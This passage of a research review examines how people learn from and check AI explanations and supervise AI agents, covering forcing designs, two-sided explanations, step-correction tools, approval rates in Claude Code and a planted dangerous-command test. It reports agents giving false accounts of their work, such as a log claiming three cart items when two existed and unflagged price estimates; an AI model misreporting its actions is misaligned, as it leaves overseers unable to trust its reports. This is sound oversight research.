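The written descriptions are better evidence that wrong explanations left people with flawed strategies. The wrong-explanation group scored 7.8 points lower than the advice-only group, and the difference was significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.046). It also scored lower than the other two groups, but those differences could be due to chance. People may have learned to recognize the styles from correctly labelled pictures while picking up wrong ideas about what defines them. A classification test alone would miss those wrong ideas, which would matter to anyone who had to justify a decision or explain the subject.

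Two features of the design may have limited the harm. All participants read a correct description of each style at the start and could reopen it during practice. They could also learn from the labels alone. The advice-only group improved as much as the group with correct explanations, so those explanations added no measurable benefit beyond seeing 12 pictures with the right answers.

### What an unaided test has to include

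People can score well with the AI present by copying it. If they have analytical understanding, they should still have it when the AI is gone, so the best test is to give them new problems afterwards, without help. The problems should require the same method, as the second pair of numbers does in the greatest-common-divisor example, but they have to be new because people might otherwise remember the answers. A comparison group should practise without the explanation, and a test beforehand can show whether the groups started at the same level.

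Practice scores are a poor substitute for scores on a test without help. *Beyond Access* (2026) compared students in an undergraduate statistics course who practised with guided AI help, unrestricted AI or no AI. The unrestricted group had the highest average in the last practice session. In the quiz without help that followed, the guided group scored 16 points higher than the unrestricted group and 23 points higher than the group without AI. Only the 23-point difference was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 5 to 39 points). The guided group also led by about 14 points in the final exam, but that could have been chance.

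### Do explanations teach more than answers?

Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Math Education with Large Language Models*, compared explanations with answers alone. In their first experiment, 1,200 people practised high-school mathematics problems. Some saw only the correct answer, while others also saw an explanation from a language model. Some had to try each problem before receiving this help, and others received it first. All then answered new, similar questions without help.

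People who had seen explanations did better on the test than people who had seen only answers, especially if they had tried the problems first. The difference was small when the help came first. For that case, *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models in academic subjects, gives test scores of 50% to 52% with answers only and 50% to 55% with ordinary explanations. Both groups had scored between 85% and 90% in practice.

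According to Kumar and colleagues, people improved because they adopted the strategies in the explanations. The researchers instructed one version of the AI to act like a human tutor, and it suggested making a problem easier by choosing a value for an unspecified number, a strategy people can use on many other problems. People who saw explanations also felt that they had learned more, and on average they were right. A feeling of having understood can therefore be accurate, but it takes a later test to tell whether it is.

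A second experiment included explanations with arithmetic errors and wrong final answers. People who practised with these learned less than people who saw correct explanations but more than people who saw only the correct answer. The harm from a wrong explanation probably depends on whether the error is in the part the reader will reuse. An arithmetic error can leave the method intact, so a reader may still learn how to approach the problem, but an explanation that attributes Art Deco features to Art Nouveau contains no such method.

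These explanations were tidy accounts of how to solve a problem. People might learn more or less from a long trace with abandoned attempts.

### Practice that people skip

Explanations can teach people only if they read them, and many ask for the answer instead. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had people solve fraction problems with or without GPT-5. They then removed the AI without warning, and everyone attempted three more problems alone. In the larger of two such experiments (585 people analysed), those who had used the AI solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for those who had not (p = 0.019).

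The smaller experiment found a wider gap, 57% against 74%, but the researchers had excluded people who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems. People with the AI could pass this cutoff by copying, so more weak participants stayed in their group. The researchers fixed this flaw in the second experiment.

In the larger experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so this difference doesn't show that asking for hints prevents the harm. Those who had access but said they never used it solved 89%, much more than the group without access, so people who made different choices probably differed in other ways, such as motivation. All of these groups had done about equally well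 on a test at the start, but it contained only three easy problems.

*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on whether people could be steered away from asking for answers. Its 704 participants also practised fractions and then took a test alone. Most had an AI assistant that explained how to approach each problem and gave the full solution only on request. Between problems, some of this group saw feedback on how much help they had requested and what that meant for their skills, with a prompt to think about whether they understood the method.

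The feedback cut the odds of requesting a full answer by 53% and raised the odds of a correct answer in the test by 51%. This would raise a 60% chance of solving a test problem to about 69%. Another intervention awarded 10 points for a correct answer reached alone or with general guidance, but only 1 point after a request for the full solution. It had no detectable effect on either outcome.

Both experiments used simple arithmetic, tested people a few minutes later, and did not vary how the AI displayed its reasoning. They are evidence that people learn more when they do the work themselves, even if the AI offers a good explanation at every step.

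### Explanations designed to teach

The content of an explanation can also matter. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, had 628 people choose suitable exercises for others. A one-sided explanation listed everything in favour of the AI's choice, while a contrastive explanation compared it with the choice a typical person would probably make. If most people would choose running, for example, a contrastive explanation might say only why swimming is better for someone with a bad knee.

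People who saw contrastive explanations improved their independent decisions significantly more than people who saw one-sided ones, and their decisions with the AI were no less accurate. Buçinca and colleagues think this is because a contrastive explanation addresses only the gap in the reader's knowledge. Contrasting the AI's choice with the predicted human choice taught people more than contrasting it with a random alternative, but the difference was only marginally significant, so it is not certain that anticipating the reader's mistake helped. The practitioners at IBM had reported that users often ask "why not?", which a contrastive explanation answers in advance.

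An explanation can also be rated highly without helping people learn. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), language models gave high ratings to explanations written by another AI system, but people who studied them did no better than people who worked out the strategy alone. Short explanations by human experts, which concentrated on the main rule, did help learners who had started with higher scores, but this result comes from an exploratory subgroup analysis and needs to be replicated.

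Learners can also write the explanations themselves. In *Practice Less, Explain More* (2026), 92 people practised calculus for an hour. One group had to explain steps in their own words and received feedback from a language model. They completed far fewer problems than people who did not have to explain anything, but their accuracy on the final test was not significantly different. On new problems that lacked the information needed to solve them, their explanations scored 11.9 percentage points higher (p = 0.03). They did not choose the right option significantly more often (p = 0.18), so the clearest gain was in explaining what was missing.

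## Trials of tools for questioning and correcting an answer

The calculus students who had to explain their steps got through fewer problems, but they had to think about each one. Some designers have tried a similar trade with tools that make people do something before accepting an AI system's answer, such as choosing their own answer first, replying to a question or correcting a step.

Trials of these tools often report that people accept fewer wrong answers. That can mean they judge answers better or are just more suspicious of all of them, so the share of right answers they accept matters too.

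### Answering before the AI does

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that interrupts a quick decision so that people think before they act. Medicine and aviation used the idea first, in checklists and in "diagnostic time-outs", in which a doctor pauses to reconsider a diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI advice.

Participants looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion at once, with an explanation that gave the carbohydrate saving and flavour match for each replacement. In the three forcing designs, the suggestion and explanation appeared only after a delay. One design showed them when the participant clicked a button, another after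 the participant made a first choice, and the third after 30 seconds. The analysis covers 199 people.

| | No AI | Explanation at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient found, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient found when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's wrong ingredient accepted | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points. But people without AI found the right ingredient in 49% of the questions that the AI got wrong, so the designs offset a little under half of the harm from the bad advice.

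Forcing made no detectable difference to accuracy across all the questions. Judging from the published averages, when the AI was right, people found the ingredient about 72% of the time with an immediate explanation and 67% with forcing. The AI was right on three-quarters of the questions, so this small loss nearly cancelled the larger gain on the rest. If both effects stayed the same size, forcing would lower overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 79% of the time. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the strictest designs only in the few cases where they are likely to improve the decision.

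The gain required more effort from people, who rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). When the AI was wrong, they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the trial gives no reason to prefer a 30-second wait to a button.

The researchers also compared people who enjoy demanding mental work with people who don't, and concluded that forcing mainly helped those who do. This holds for the full task, which included choosing the best replacement. But when the AI was wrong, the two groups improved about equally at finding the ingredient, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%.

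### Questions in place of reasons

In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) tried phrasing explanations as questions. For example, suppose the claim is that a city has banned umbrellas because umbrellas injure people every year. With an ordinary explanation, the reader would be told that the reason does not support the claim. With a question, the reader would have to decide whether a ban follows from the fact that umbrellas injure people.

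MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking* describes an experiment in which 204 people judged whether statements on divisive social issues were logically valid. People who received questions recognized more of the flawed statements than people who received ordinary explanations or no feedback. The paper also reports that the questions made people want more information before making up their minds.

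That reaction would help someone about to act on bad advice, but it also suggests that some of the gain may have come from general suspicion. The AI in this experiment was always correct, so the gain doesn't show whether questions protect people from an AI that is wrong. An AI that has misjudged an argument could ask a misleading question about it.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 participants used AI to help with writing tasks. Before reviewing the AI's draft, one group had to identify the assumptions in its plan, a list of the steps it proposed to follow. A second group had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different, a third had to do both, and a fourth went straight to the draft.

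Suppose the task is to report on a long set of product reviews, and the plan assumes that they all describe the same version of the product. A question about assumptions could lead the user to notice this, while a question about changing one of the steps might not.

The question about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not increase mental effort. However, users found the "what if" question more helpful, and Ghosh and colleagues warn that asking both may be useless or even harmful. The reduction in overreliance is encouraging for reasoning displays because users can often recognize a mistaken assumption. But it could again come partly from a general reluctance to accept drafts.

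### The case for and against a claim

A two-sided explanation makes the reader choose between arguments. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested such explanations with 80 people, with 16 assigned to each display. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them false, that other people had based on Wikipedia and written to be hard to verify.

Some participants saw only the claim. Others also saw ten passages from Wikipedia, ChatGPT's explanation of why the claim was true or false, or both. The last group saw two explanations by ChatGPT, one for the claim and one against it. ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, judged 78% of the claims correctly.

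The last column of the table shows d′, calculated from the published percentages. The calculation counts a judgement that matched ChatGPT's verdict as acceptance, even if the participant had not seen that verdict.

| Display | Correct when ChatGPT was right | Correct when ChatGPT was wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 0.25 |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 0.91 |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.74 |
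| Two-sided explanation | 73% | 56% | 0.76 |
| Passages and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% | 0.95 |

With two-sided explanations, people were right 21 percentage points more often when ChatGPT was wrong and 14 points less often when it was right. Both differences were significant. The second argument made people less inclined to agree with ChatGPT but hardly improved their ability to tell when it was wrong, as measured by d′. With these figures, two-sided explanations would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were right less than 60% of the time. In the exam-problem study by Palod and colleagues, the two-sided explanation also mainly led people to accept fewer answers.

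One of the published examples shows when a second argument can help. The claim, which was true, was that a single spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. The argument against it cited proposals for future missions as evidence of a second visit, and said that 14 known moons contradicted "more than 13". A reader can see that both points are wrong without knowing any astronomy.

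The other claim, that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history with 2,326 wins, was false. Torre ranked third in one explanation and fifth in the other, and neither gave the reader a way to find out which was correct. Participants most often decided by how strong each argument seemed (42% of the reasons they gave). In another 27% of cases, they noticed that both explanations supported the same answer, because ChatGPT had failed to argue the side it was given.

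Reading the Wikipedia passages took 2.5 minutes per claim, while reading the one-sided explanation took 1.0 minute. People with the passages did slightly better than people with two-sided explanations when ChatGPT was right, and about equally well when it was wrong. Only 16 people saw each display, so small differences mean little. A newer model might also argue a false case more skilfully than GPT-3.5 did.

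### A warning, highlights or a missing answer

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three simple additions to a chatbot's advice. Their 397 participants answered two difficult law-school questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered each question first on their own and again after seeing advice from GPT-4o.

The control group saw a recommended answer with an explanation. A second group also saw a fixed disclaimer, which began "Remember to verify this information". For a third group, the researchers highlighted words that the model had given a low probability. The fourth group saw reasoning in support of an answer but not the answer itself, which they had to work out.

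The table gives the results for the law-school questions, but only for cases in which the advice differed from the person's first answer. The d′ values again come from the published rates.

| Advice | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and explanation | 66% | 56% | 0.26 |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 |
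| With the answer left out | 58% | 37% | 0.53 |

Leaving out the answer and highlighting each significantly reduced the share of bad advice that people followed. People followed less of the good advice too, although that drop was not significant. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the "appropriate reliance ratio", the rate of following good advice divided by the rate of following bad advice. It rose from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04).

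The evidence that a one-sentence stock disclaimer worked better than the more elaborate designs is weak, and such a result would be surprising. Bo and colleagues ran 36 tests of this kind across both tasks, so one or two would probably come out significant by chance. The p values also appear to be one-sided, because two identical rates have a p of 0.5, where a two-sided test would give about 1. A two-sided test of the disclaimer would give a p of roughly 0.08. The disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio on the jar estimates, and the researchers expect people to stop noticing such a warning over time.

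On the jar estimates, when the answer was left out, participants had to finish the calculation to see what number the AI recommended. The share who moved towards good advice fell from 91% to 67%, and the share who moved towards bad advice fell from 85% to 57%. These rates give a d′ of 0.30 with the answer and 0.26 without it, so leaving it out did not help participants tell good advice from bad. Many people seem to have skipped the calculation and kept their own estimate, whether or not the advice would have improved it.

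People who had to work out the recommendation spent nearly twice as long on the advice as the control group did, relative to the time each group had spent on its first estimate. All three additions also made people rate the advice as less helpful.

### Better judgement or more suspicion

The strongest evidence of improved judgement is for Buçinca and colleagues' forcing designs. For finding the ingredient, d′, which measures how well people told right answers from wrong ones, was about 0.2 with an immediate explanation and 0.5 with forcing. These estimates are rough because the acceptance rate for right answers has to be worked out from the averages. But overreliance fell by 16 percentage points, while acceptance of right answers fell by only about 5. If people had only become more suspicious, both would probably have fallen by similar amounts.

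A person who has to think before seeing the AI's suggestion has something to compare it with. In the meal task, this was useful because people without AI were right about half the time on the questions the AI got wrong. It would be much less useful to someone who has no idea how to solve the problem.

The second argument in a two-sided explanation doesn't necessarily add evidence. A reader who can spot a contradiction, as in the Neptune example, may judge better, but the two accounts of Joe Torre's ranking can only make the reader less sure. The Wikipedia passages did contain independent evidence, and d′ was highest in the two groups that had them.

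### Correcting a single step

A user who rejects a wrong answer still needs a right one. Schröppel built a tool that lets users point to a faulty step and have the model continue from there. It works with any language model because it uses instructions and a worked example in the prompt instead of extra training.

The prompt has the model write a solution as a series of steps, each with everything a reader needs to check it. The model tags what a step is meant to find as "Goal", what it relies on as "Premise", and its result as "Partial". Other tags mark the problem's facts, its question, and the final answer. A premise can also refer to an earlier part. In one of the published examples, the premise "w=1+8" refers to part 2. The interface turns these references into links, so a user can click on a premise to highlight where it came from.

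The bathroom problem from the error-finding experiments shows how a correction works. The width is 60 inches, or 5 feet, and the length is 120 inches, but step 4 wrongly converts this to 12 feet. In the tagged format, step 4 might look like this:

- **Goal:** Convert the length to feet.
- **Premise (from step 2):** The length is 120 inches.
- **Premise (from step 3):** A foot is 12 inches.
- **Partial:** 120 ÷ 12 = 12 feet.

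A user who clicks on the first premise sees step 2 highlighted and can confirm the 120 inches. The second premise is also right, so the mistake must be in the division. The user comments on step 4 that 120 ÷ 12 is 10. The program then sends the model the problem, steps 1 to 3 and the comment. The model writes a new step 4 with a length of 10 feet and a new step 5 with an area of 50 square feet. The user then checks the revised solution.

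The benefit depends on the user choosing the step where the mistake was made. If the user sees that 60 square feet is wrong but comments on step 5, the program keeps step 4 and its incorrect figure of 12 feet. The comment might still lead the model to correct the mistake, but the model has to continue from text that includes it.

### Whether people corrected more errors

Schröppel tested the format on 80 people, after excluding 42 who had failed attention checks or repeatedly copied text. Each person checked Llama 3.3 70B's solutions to four school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Two solutions were correct, and two contained mistakes the model had made itself. One group saw the tagged steps and the other saw ordinary step-by-step text. Participants who thought a solution was wrong commented on the faulty step, and the model rewrote the rest.

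| | Tagged steps (37 people) | Ordinary text (43 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First solutions judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
| People who recognized at least one wrong solution | 13 | 24 |
| Wrong solutions corrected, among those people | 36% | 60% |
| Usefulness, out of 7 | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Ease of use, out of 7 | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Trust, out of 7 | 6.13 | 6.03 |

Only perceived usefulness and ease of use improved significantly. Both performance measures were lower with the tagged steps, but not significantly. The 6-point difference in judgement has a margin of error of about 11 points, so any real benefit was probably less than 5 points. The comparison of corrections is much less certain because it had 13 people in one group and 24 in the other.

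Only 35% of the people with tagged steps ever recognized a wrong solution, compared with 56% of the people with ordinary text, which is a cause for concern. Fisher's exact test gives a p value of roughly 0.08, which is not enough to conclude that the tagged format makes errors harder to notice, but there is no sign that it makes them easier to notice. The improvement in perceived usefulness is also borderline. Schröppel used a one-sided test for the ratings, and a two-sided test would give a p value of about 0.09 for usefulness and 0.04 for ease of use.

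Schröppel acknowledges that length may be one reason for the disappointing results. The tagged solutions averaged 1,089 tokens, compared with 345 for the ordinary ones. Some of the extra tokens were tags that users didn't see, but the steps were also wordier because each one had to repeat its context. Zhou and colleagues' interactive displays, which did help people find errors, presented solutions of only four to seven steps.

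The type of error may also matter, since Zhou and colleagues planted their errors, while Llama made its own. If a model misreads the problem at the start, every link can still lead to the right place. Because the same model writes the steps and the links, it may also leave out a link that would have exposed the mistake. ReasonDiag, Chen and colleagues' tool for diagnosing long traces, has GPT-5 identify the earlier steps that each step relies on. This separates linking the steps from writing them, although GPT-5 can also make mistakes.

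The trial compared two ways of writing a solution, and both groups could ask for corrections, so it doesn't show whether correcting a step works better than typing an ordinary reply such as "check the length in feet".

### Editing reasoning as a tree

Many questions people ask a chatbot have no correct answer, but the chatbot's reasoning can still rest on a wrong assumption about the user. *Interactive Reasoning*, by Pang and colleagues, presents a tool called Hippo for such questions. Hippo uses GPT-4o to arrange a reasoning trace from DeepSeek R1 as a tree, with broad topics that branch into details. Users can add, edit, delete or regenerate any part before R1 writes its answer from the revised text.

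Hippo also looks for places where the user's knowledge would help. In the paper's example, someone asks where to travel during spring break, and the trace contains the line "Wait, what is the user's budget?" before suggesting cheap options. Hippo stops at that line and asks the user, who can give a figure or skip the question.

Sixteen people tried Hippo and a plain-text version of the reasoning that they could also edit. They considered two dilemmas, including whether to confront a friend who keeps eating their food, and rated each tool from 1 to 7.

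| Rating | Editable text | Hippo | p value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the reasoning | 4.19 | 5.75 | 0.003 |
| Making sense of the reasoning | 5.19 | 6.44 | 0.004 |
| Awareness of its assumptions | 4.69 | 6.25 | 0.012 |
| Confidence in the decision | 5.06 | 6.06 | 0.049 |
| Caution when reading the answer | 3.56 | 4.31 | 0.267 |
| Satisfaction with the answer | 5.50 | 6.06 | 0.147 |
| Would use it for important decisions | 4.00 | 5.25 | 0.089 |

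People felt more in control with Hippo, but they rarely changed anything unless prompted. All 16 participants answered its questions. With the plain text, only four added their own experiences or opinions, and one said, "I know that I can edit, but I don't know where to start." A tool may therefore help users more by asking about a specific assumption than by making every line editable.

However, too many questions can put people off. One participant said that if the model had to check so often, "I just felt that the model is not that good". A neuroscientist later tried Hippo on a question about memory. The neuroscientist had little to contribute when Hippo stopped at a mechanism the model was unsure of, and partway through wanted to skip to the answer.

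The dilemmas had no right answers, so the study could not measure sensitivity, and the increase in confidence is hard to interpret. It may reflect a better understanding of the decision, or only satisfaction at having been consulted. After using Hippo, seven people were more cautious about the final answer, seven were less cautious and two were neutral. One of the less cautious participants trusted the answer to match their feedback.

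Hippo can also appear to reveal more about the model than it does. When a user points to a sentence in the answer, the tool highlights related parts of the tree. GPT-4o chooses these links by comparing meanings, and Pang and colleagues acknowledge that the links do not show what caused the model to write the sentence.

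## Studies of people supervising AI agents step by step

Someone who overlooks a wrong assumption in Hippo gets a poor answer, which they can still ignore. But an AI agent uses software to carry out tasks, so its mistake may already have changed a file or spent money by the time anyone reads about it. People can supervise an agent by approving its plan before it starts, approving or stopping its actions as it works, or checking the result afterwards.

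### Actions as steps

When an AI system acts, a step may be a command, a file edit or a purchase. Suppose an agent freeing up space on a computer writes "These backups are duplicates, so I can delete them" and then deletes a folder. The computer can record the command, its output, and the files that existed before and after. The sentence about duplicates is the agent's own account of why it acted.

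If an agent says it deleted a folder because the files in it were duplicates, a supervisor can check the record to see whether the folder is gone and compare its contents with the remaining files to see whether they were duplicates. Neither check shows whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that the agent actually deleted the files for that reason, and models' explanations of their own behaviour have proved unreliable. But a supervisor who finds that the files were not duplicates can restore them without knowing the agent's reason.

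Displays often mix a record of what the agent did with the agent's own account of it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft interface for supervising an agent that operates a web browser. One participant who was ordering food read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, but the cart in the browser contained only two.

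### Taking part in planning and execution

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people get better results by helping to plan an agent's work, supervising its actions, or both. The 248 participants used an agent based on GPT-3.5 for six simulated tasks, such as exchanging currency and booking a flight. The agent first wrote a numbered plan and then turned each main step into one action.

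The researchers divided participants into four groups. One group took part in planning and could add, delete, edit or split steps. A second took part in execution, seeing each action before it happened, and could approve it, comment on it or replace it. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither. The table shows how often the task ended correctly.

| Task | Original plan | Neither | Execution only | Planning only | Both |
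|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| TV repair booking | Flawed | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Alarm setting | Sound | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Flight booking | Sound | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | Sound | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Neither involving users in planning nor having them supervise execution significantly improved average success. Involvement in planning improved results on the currency task but worsened them on the alarm task, where the original plan was already correct. Supervising execution helped on the trip task because the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request, and some participants corrected it.

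The currency task shows how a plausible plan can mislead people. The user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 US dollars. The plan included both transactions, with sensible details, but put them under one main step. Because the agent carried out only one action per main step, it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. To prevent this, participants had to split the step in two.

Among participants who could not edit the plan, 80% to 89% trusted it, although it never produced the right result. When the researchers asked about the execution, more than half still trusted the outcome. Even people who approved every action could not fix the problem, because the missing sale never came up for approval and they had no way to add a step. Park and colleagues had found that omissions are hard to notice in written reasoning, and approving actions one at a time can hide them too.

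The flaw came partly from this system's rules. An ordinary plan can reasonably list two transactions under one heading, but this agent would carry out only one of them. Participants had to remember that from a tutorial, so someone could understand the task well and still miss the problem.

Taking part did not make people's trust more accurate either. This result is hard to interpret because He and colleagues counted trust in a plan as correct only if they themselves had given the plan their top rating. The credit card plan fell short of that rating, yet the agent completed the task 78% of the time when nobody intervened, so trusting the plan was often reasonable. They write in the appendix that a missing step prevented the agent from completing the task correctly, which conflicts with the 78% success rate.

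Trust in the execution is a better measure because the researchers compared it with the actual result. People correctly judged whether to trust it about 65% of the time, whether or not they had supervised the actions. Taking part required more mental effort and left people less confident. The agent was much weaker than current ones, so the success rates are out of date. But a better agent could still write a convincing plan that omits something.

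### Debugging a long run

Developers need to find out where an agent went wrong to prevent it from happening again. Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, interviewed five developers who build teams of agents. The developers described reading 50 to 100 or more messages for a single task. The researchers then built AGDebugger, which lets a developer return to an earlier message, edit it and rerun the agents from there.

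They tested it on two failed runs by a team of five agents. In one, the agents had to find the baseball player with the most walks for the 1977 New York Yankees and report how many at bats he had, but they often gave the figures for a more famous player. This run contained 71 messages and 6,368 words, and the other contained 90 messages and 7,230 words.

Six people experienced with language models had 15 minutes to diagnose each agent run. With AGDebugger, they spent about 10 of those minutes reading before trying any edits. Five of the six preferred it to a version without the reset feature, but their descriptions of the errors were equally good with both.

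Another eight people received a list of the errors and had 30 minutes to steer one of the runs to the right answer. All eight edited messages, but only two succeeded. One told the agents to write code instead of searching the web, and the other told them to sort a table before reading it. Both edited messages near the beginning of the run.

Like deleting a sentence from a reasoning trace, editing a step and rerunning the agent tests whether that step affected the result. But a single success after an edit may be luck. Some actions also can't be repeated safely. AGDebugger can restore an agent's earlier state, but it can't reverse effects outside the agent, such as a sent email.

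### How long it takes to read every step

The messages in these two runs averaged 80 to 90 words. At a typical adult reading speed of 240 words a minute, a message of that length takes just over 20 seconds to read. Reading every message would take 27 minutes for the shorter run and 30 for the longer one, about twice as long as participants had.

For a run with 600 steps, at 20 seconds a step, the calculation is

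600 × 20 seconds = 12,000 seconds = 3 hours 20 minutes

This is only the time needed to read the steps, and opening a file to confirm an edit or looking up a source would add to it. In the cost-of-checking formula, c would be over three hours, spent on a task the person had delegated to save time. A person could read 60 randomly chosen steps in 20 minutes, but if only one step were wrong, there would be a 10% chance that the sample included it.

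### Approvals and interruptions in everyday use

Records from deployed agents show what people do when no researcher has asked them to check anything. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions, including sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time, Claude Code users had to approve each action unless they turned this setting off. The study also counted interruptions, when a user stops the agent while it is working. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

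| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with all actions approved automatically | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns interrupted by the user | 5% | About 9% |

The first row compares users with fewer than 50 sessions to those with about 750. Anthropic suggests that experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, which would explain why both figures rise. Someone who approves every action can reject one at the prompt, so has less need to interrupt.

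Other explanations are possible. People who reach 750 sessions may have been more comfortable with automation from the start, and may give the agent different work. Some may have changed the setting because they disliked the prompts, without becoming better at judging the agent.

The logs can't show whether users understood what the agent was doing. Users who interrupted the agent had not necessarily found a mistake. When Anthropic used Claude to classify the reasons for interruptions, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users who didn't interrupt may have checked the work and approved of it, or may not have been watching. The logs also don't record how many errors users missed.

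### A planted dangerous command

High approval rates are similarly ambiguous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests, but careful users would also approve nearly everything if the agent rarely proposed anything harmful.

To test how well people review these requests, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. During each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) rejected. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

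Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a second AI model, rather than the user, reviews actions. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Testers caught only 6 commands that auto mode missed, so using both would have raised the total to 943, or 89.6%.

Anthropic used these results to justify making auto mode the default, and the conditions may have made people look worse than they are. The testers worked in a test environment and had none of their own files to lose. The announcement also gives no false-alarm rates from the experiment for either the testers or auto mode. It is still worrying that 86% of the testers approved commands that were supposed to be obviously dangerous.

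For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Reviewing the code would not reveal, for example, that an agent had read a file of passwords while working.

Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who did not. Heavy users may encounter more incidents and also have more requests to approve, so this finding doesn't show that awareness makes people careless. The survey relies on self-reported habits, and its sample was not representative of developers in general.

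### Reviewing selected steps

A supervisor with limited time can choose to review only the most important steps. In a survey for *Hedwig* (2026), 11 of 21 experienced users of coding agents preferred to check in at key milestones, and another two preferred to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened.

A plan is one such milestone, and users of Claude Code evidently give plans more attention than individual actions. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of its permission requests. However, users may reject a sound plan because they prefer a different one, so the higher rejection rate doesn't prove that people are good at finding mistakes in plans.

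Supervisors could also choose which actions to review based on possible harm. In Anthropic's autonomy study, only 0.8% of agents' actions through the company's API appeared irreversible. At that rate, a 600-step run would contain about five such actions, which someone could read in under two minutes. The number would vary by task, and supervisors would need a reliable way to identify these actions.

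Flagging only risky actions can also miss ordinary mistakes. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked people to use Magentic-UI to find out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave the wrong answer. In six cases, the agent could not find the child ticket price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them worked out the right answer. Estimating a ticket price isn't dangerous, so a filter for dangerous actions would be unlikely to flag it.

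### Checking the result

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then had 12 people judge answers from completed runs using three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the agent's actions, a written justification with links to screenshots, and a specification. The specification listed what a correct answer required (for example, that the search covered trains on Friday) and the assumptions the agent had made.

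People recognized 9 of 23 wrong answers as wrong with the flowchart, 12 with the written justification and 15 with the specification. They took almost nine minutes per answer with the specification and six and a half with the others. These differences could be due to chance or to the questions, which were different for each summary. But participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the process looked sensible. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable".

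The researchers combined the specification with the full trace and tested this display on 12 new people. Each person judged four answers with the combined display and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

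The published averages imply that people missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. Accuracy rose slightly with the new display only because people wrongly rejected no right answers, compared with two with the ordinary trace. People were also more confident when they missed an error with the new display.

The green check marks beside completed requirements may have contributed to this confidence. The researchers added them by hand based on the agent's own account, even where it was false, so a check mark showed only that the agent had reported meeting the requirement. A program that counted the items in the shopping cart would give better evidence.

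Programmers already use automatic checks of this kind when they write tests that run the code and compare its output with the expected result. But Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Tests cover only the cases someone thought to include. In the *Hedwig* survey, 13 of the 21 developers worried about subtle bugs that pass review, and 12 worried about losing their own understanding of the code.

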